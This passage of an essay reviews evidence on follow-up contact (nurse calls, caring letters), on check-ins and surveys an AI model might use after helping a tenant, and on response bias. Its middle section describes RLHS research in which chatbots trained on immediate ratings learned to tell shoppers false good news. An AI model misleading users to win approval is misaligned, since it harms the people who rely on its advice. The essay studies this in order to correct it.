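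Of the 1,752 patients who completed a call, 40% had misunderstood something or had a gap in their follow-up care. Of the patients assigned to calls, 9.3% went to an emergency department in the following week, compared with 11.9% of those not assigned to calls. There was no clear difference in hospital admissions.

It is less certain that the conversations caused the drop in emergency visits. Nurses reached fewer than half of the patients they were supposed to ring, and those patients did no better than the ones they missed. Du and colleagues suggest that the programme may have improved care more widely, for example through better discharge planning. But patients in the comparison group left the same hospitals, so they should have benefited too. The nurses left a voicemail with a number to ring, which may have helped some of the people they missed. The groups may also have differed in some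 way the researchers didn't measure, since the size of each group depended on staffing.

Trials with older emergency patients have been less encouraging. In the Netherlands, van Loon-van Gaalen, van der Linden and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of call in *Telephone follow-up to reduce unplanned hospital returns for older emergency department patients*. Patients who came in odd-numbered months were asked about problems since their visit, and those who came in even-numbered months got a satisfaction survey, according to *Frequencies and reasons for unplanned emergency department return visits by older adults*, which uses data from the same trial. MIMS's *Postdischarge phone follow-ups have no benefit on elderly patients’ return to ED* (2021) reports that the calls about problems had no clear effect on returns to hospital among the 3,175 patients. HealthDay's *Scripted Callbacks Do Not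 Prevent 30-Day Returns of ER Discharges* (2018) describes an American trial with 2,000 patients that found no reduction in returns or deaths either.

In an earlier trial, *A Randomized Trial Exploring the Effect of a Telephone Call Follow-up*, patients who got a call saw their own doctors sooner. Within 35 days, 22% of them had returned to hospital, compared with 33% of patients who got a placebo call and 27% of those who got no call. These differences could easily have been due to chance.

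A follow-up call is a good way to discover that something has gone wrong, but it may not fix the problem. Returns to hospital are a crude measure of whether these calls succeed. A nurse who hears that a wound has turned red and hot should send the patient back, and that return will count as a failure even though her advice was good.

### Letters that asked for nothing

The best-known evidence that contact itself can help comes from psychiatry. Between 1969 and 1974, researchers interviewed 3,005 people admitted to nine psychiatric units in San Francisco because they were depressed or suicidal. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) reports what happened to the 843 who had turned down further treatment or dropped out within a month. The researchers sent letters to 389 of them, chosen at random, and did not contact the others.

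Each letter came from the person who had interviewed the patient in hospital, usually for two to four hours. It said that the writer hoped things were going well and "would be glad to hear from you." The researchers typed every letter individually, varied the wording, answered any replies, and avoided asking for information or action. They sent 24 letters over five years, monthly at first and then less often.

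In the first two years, the suicide rate among people who received letters was about half the rate among those who didn't. That difference was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction. Over the whole five years it was not significant, and by the fourteenth year it had disappeared.

About a quarter of the patients wrote back to say something positive, and 11 asked the researchers to stop. One patient wrote, "You are the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered," and took the persistence as a sign that the interest was sincere. Some patients who had been too embarrassed to return to care did so through the letter-writer.

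Motto and Bostrom used state death records, coroners' files, clinics and relatives, rather than patients' replies, to find out whether the letters worked. They could also learn from these sources about patients who never wrote back. A letter could comfort a patient even if the researchers learned nothing about him from it.

Later studies give a more mixed picture. In *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues combined six randomised trials with 6,218 participants and found fewer suicide attempts a year later, but couldn't say whether deaths went up or down. In *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) found 28% lower odds of another attempt among people who got brief help. But many of their 36 trials tested therapy sessions, and they give no separate estimate for letters, cards and calls.

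The largest evaluation involved callers to a crisis line for American veterans. Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024), in *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, randomly assigned more than 100,000 of them to get nine cards over a year from either a clinician or a fellow veteran. It made no difference who signed. The researchers also compared people who were sent cards with earlier callers who weren't, and almost the same proportion of each group attempted suicide within a year (7.7% and 7.8%). After statistical adjustment, the people who were sent cards appeared more likely to use mental health care, although their unadjusted percentage was lower. This comparison is weaker than the one in San Francisco because people weren't randomly assigned to get cards or not.

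Differences between the studies might explain the results. The veterans had never met the person who signed their cards, and more than half had seen a mental health professional in the previous year. The San Francisco patients had refused treatment and heard from someone who had listened to them for hours. An automatic message from an AI assistant would be closer to the veterans' cards. Earp and colleagues' point that an AI system's attention signals less because it isn't scarce seems especially relevant here, since the San Francisco patients were moved partly because somebody had kept bothering to write.

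### Ways of hearing from the tenant

The simplest thing an assistant can do is invite the tenant to come back, which is already part of safety-netting. The invitation places no burden on her and doesn't require the developer to contact her. But the assistant learns the outcome only for people who return, and it may have no record of the letter when they do.

Memory would supply that record, and some assistants can already keep notes from one conversation to the next. A useful note would be short: the date of the letter, what she wanted from it, and when the landlord had to pay. She might not want even that kept. If she shares a tablet with her flatmate, who is the landlord's nephew, the note could do more harm than the letter. The assistant should ask her before saving the note, and she should be able to see it and delete it. The assistant should also treat the note as out of date, since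 she may have moved in with her sister and stopped caring about the reference.

A scheduled check-in reaches people who wouldn't think to come back. The assistant might ask a tenant, "The landlord's deadline is 14 May. Would you like me to ask you that day whether the money has come?" If she agrees, she has chosen both the contact and the date. The message on her lock screen should read "the reminder you asked for" and leave out the landlord, since someone else may see it. If she ignores it, the assistant shouldn't send another.

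Very few people in the letter studies asked to stop receiving cards, including only 70 of the roughly 94,000 veterans in the main comparison. This doesn't show that the others wanted the cards, because throwing a card away is easier than calling to stop them. A developer that takes a low opt-out rate as approval will overestimate how welcome its messages are.

The developer also has a commercial interest in the tenant's return. A nurse who calls a patient hopes he won't need to come back, while a company that sells subscriptions gains if a check-in brings the tenant back to the product. The same message could be meant to help her or to sell to her, and she can't easily tell which. To keep check-ins from becoming advertisements, the developer can let her answer yes or no from the message itself, without opening the app. It can also judge check-ins by how many problems they find and solve.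 If it judges them by how many people start a new conversation, its staff will eventually write messages to start conversations rather than to find problems.

Check-ins also need a way to get help to people who report problems. The nurses in Du and colleagues' study could arrange a referral when they found a problem. If the tenant replies that the landlord has refused to pay, and the assistant can only say it is sorry, her reply has helped the developer but not her.

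The assistant could instead hear from someone the tenant trusts, such as the tenants' union volunteer, or ask that person to check on her. A third party can sometimes judge whether a need was met when the recipient can't, and may notice things she wouldn't type. When the problem is a deposit, the assistant should do this only if she has named the person and knows what they will be told. The volunteer also has to agree, since otherwise he is left feeling responsible for a stranger's problem. She needs to be able to change her mind, because she may later want to avoid someone she trusts now.

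The case for contacting someone without permission is stronger if a user seems to be in danger of killing himself. But a user who expects the assistant to tell his mother may say less next time, and the assistant can't see whether she is at home or is part of the problem. These are reasons to ask him early, while he is calm, whom he would want it to contact.

Finally, the developer could survey people some weeks after they asked for help. A survey doesn't do much for the tenant herself, but it can show how often letters fail. To find out which letters fail, the developer has to keep her letter, get her permission to use it, and connect it to her answer. The survey should ask what happened rather than how satisfied she is. Nearly half of the surveyed comparison patients in Du and colleagues' study strongly agreed that they clearly understood their instructions. The researchers think it plausible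 that some of them had gaps like those the nurses found, but hadn't noticed because nobody prompted them.

### Training on simulated outcomes

Real outcomes are hard to collect, so a developer might try to simulate them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* to correct a fault in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training assistants. In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

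The fault is that people rate the answer before they have lived with the result. For example, a shopper who wants an 8K television may give a chatbot a high rating for telling her that a certain television has 8K resolution. If it doesn't, her rating still goes into training, which then rewards false good news more than true bad news.

Liang and colleagues define the value of a conversation to the user as U = Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is how good things are for her at step t after the conversation and γ is a discount that makes distant steps count for less. Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so a rater has to estimate it. The *foresight value* is the average of U over the states of the world that the user now believes are likely, and the *hindsight value* is the average over the states that are likely according to a separate simulator. An assistant can raise the foresight value by misleading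 the user, but it can't raise the hindsight value that way if the simulator isn't given what the assistant told her.

Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), works like this:

1. A simulated customer with a hidden preference asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the customer can't.
2. The customer picks one of the products, or none.
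3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television has 8K.
4. The simulated customer compares two such episodes, knowing how each turned out, and says which service was better.
5. Training uses these comparisons in place of ratings given on the spot.

The researchers scored each outcome 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if she bought something that lacked what she needed. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, a customer who paid $800 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one was $600 would score 0.75.

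When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers grew more satisfied during training, while their real score fell below zero. When it was trained with hindsight, both rose. The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with chatbots trained in each way. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot questions, and made a decision. Right after deciding, participants rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of five and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

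Customers were therefore equally happy with the two chatbots at the end of the conversation, when the tenant types "perfect, thanks". A developer that measured satisfaction only at that point would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

Still, the method is a limited substitute for hearing from people. In this experiment, the researchers gave every shopper her requirement, so nobody could have misjudged the need. The simulator only had to look up in a table whether a television has 8K. There is no such table for whether a landlord will refuse a reference, so a simulator would have to guess from whatever it has learned about landlords. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture real situations that unfold over many stages.

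They are right that a mistaken simulator gives the assistant no reason to mislead the user. But it can still train the assistant to give bad advice. If the simulator assumes that landlords who get a firm letter pay without retaliating, training will favour firm letters, and no simulated tenant will lose her reference for sending one. Developers build simulated tenants from their existing ideas about tenants, which are what Tronto wants the response to correct. A simulated tenant can show that the assistant oversold its letter, but she is unlikely to complain about anything the simulator doesn't represent. Only real tenants can show whether the simulator is wrong about them.

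### Who writes back

Replies from real tenants can also mislead the developer, depending on who replies. Suppose 1,000 people got help with deposit letters, and the letter did nothing for 300 of them. The developer invited everyone to report how it went.

If annoyed people write back more often, perhaps 20% of the 300 whose letters failed will reply, and 5% of the 700 whose letters worked. That makes 60 complaints and 35 thank-yous, so 63% of the replies report failure. If grateful people write back more often, the rates might be reversed. That makes 15 complaints and 140 thank-yous, so 10% of the replies report failure, even though the letters are equally good in both cases.

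The size of the error depends on the ratio between the two reply rates. If people whose letters failed are four times as likely to write, the odds of failure among the replies are four times the true odds. Here the true odds are 300 to 700, so the odds among the replies are 12 to 7, a failure rate of 63%. To correct this figure, the developer would need to know the ratio, which it can't work out from the replies. It would also get 60 complaints and 35 thank-yous if 63% of the letters had failed and everyone was equally likely to write.

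More replies of the same kind don't help. With 15 complaints and 140 thank-yous, the developer has heard from 155 people and knows nothing about the other 845. Anywhere from 15 to 860 of the 1,000 letters could have failed.

Asking 100 people chosen at random gives a much better estimate of the failure rate. Suppose 80 answer and 24 of them report failure. If the 20 who didn't answer all got their money, the failure rate in the sample is 24%. If none of them did, it is 44%. The sample's rate must fall within this range as long as the 80 answered truthfully. For the whole 1,000 the range is wider, roughly from the mid-teens to the low fifties, because the failure rate in a random sample can differ from the rate in the whole group.

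Asking more people would reduce the role of chance but wouldn't close the gap between 24% and 44% if a fifth of them still didn't answer. Suppose the developer instead sends one reminder to the 20 who didn't answer, and 15 reply, 9 of whom report failure. The sample then has 33 known failures and 5 unknowns, so the rate lies between 33% and 38%. But this raises the earlier worry about pestering people. One reminder seems fair, especially if the first message said there might be one, but phoning someone who has ignored two messages does not.

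Even the wider range is useful. If a simulator predicts that 5% of letters fail, and the survey finds that at least 24 of a random hundred did, the simulator is wrong about tenants. The developer can then read the 24 replies to see what the simulator left out.

### Which questions each route answers

Bennett finds three questions in Tronto's fourth phase: whether the need was met, how well, and whether there is now another need. The routes help answer these questions to different degrees. A check-in works best for the tenant herself and a random survey for later tenants.

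| Route | Was the need met? | How well? | Is there a new need? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invitation to return, with memory | Only for people who come back | If they explain what happened | Often, since a new problem is a common reason to return |
| Check-in on a date she chose | Yes, if she answers | Not from a yes or no | Only if the message leaves room to say so |
| Trusted person | Usually the visible part, such as whether she was paid | Partly, from that person's point of view | Sometimes before she mentions it |
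| Random survey | As a rate for the group, within limits | If it compares different kinds of letter | Yes, if it asks, though often too late for her |
| Simulated outcomes | No, only a prediction | No, only a prediction | Only problems that the simulator already represents |

A developer could easily miss the new need even with a good survey. The tenant who got her $900 back but lost her reference would truthfully answer yes to "Did you get your deposit back?", and the developer would count her letter as a success. To learn about the lost reference, the developer would have to ask a second question, such as "Has the letter caused you any other trouble?"
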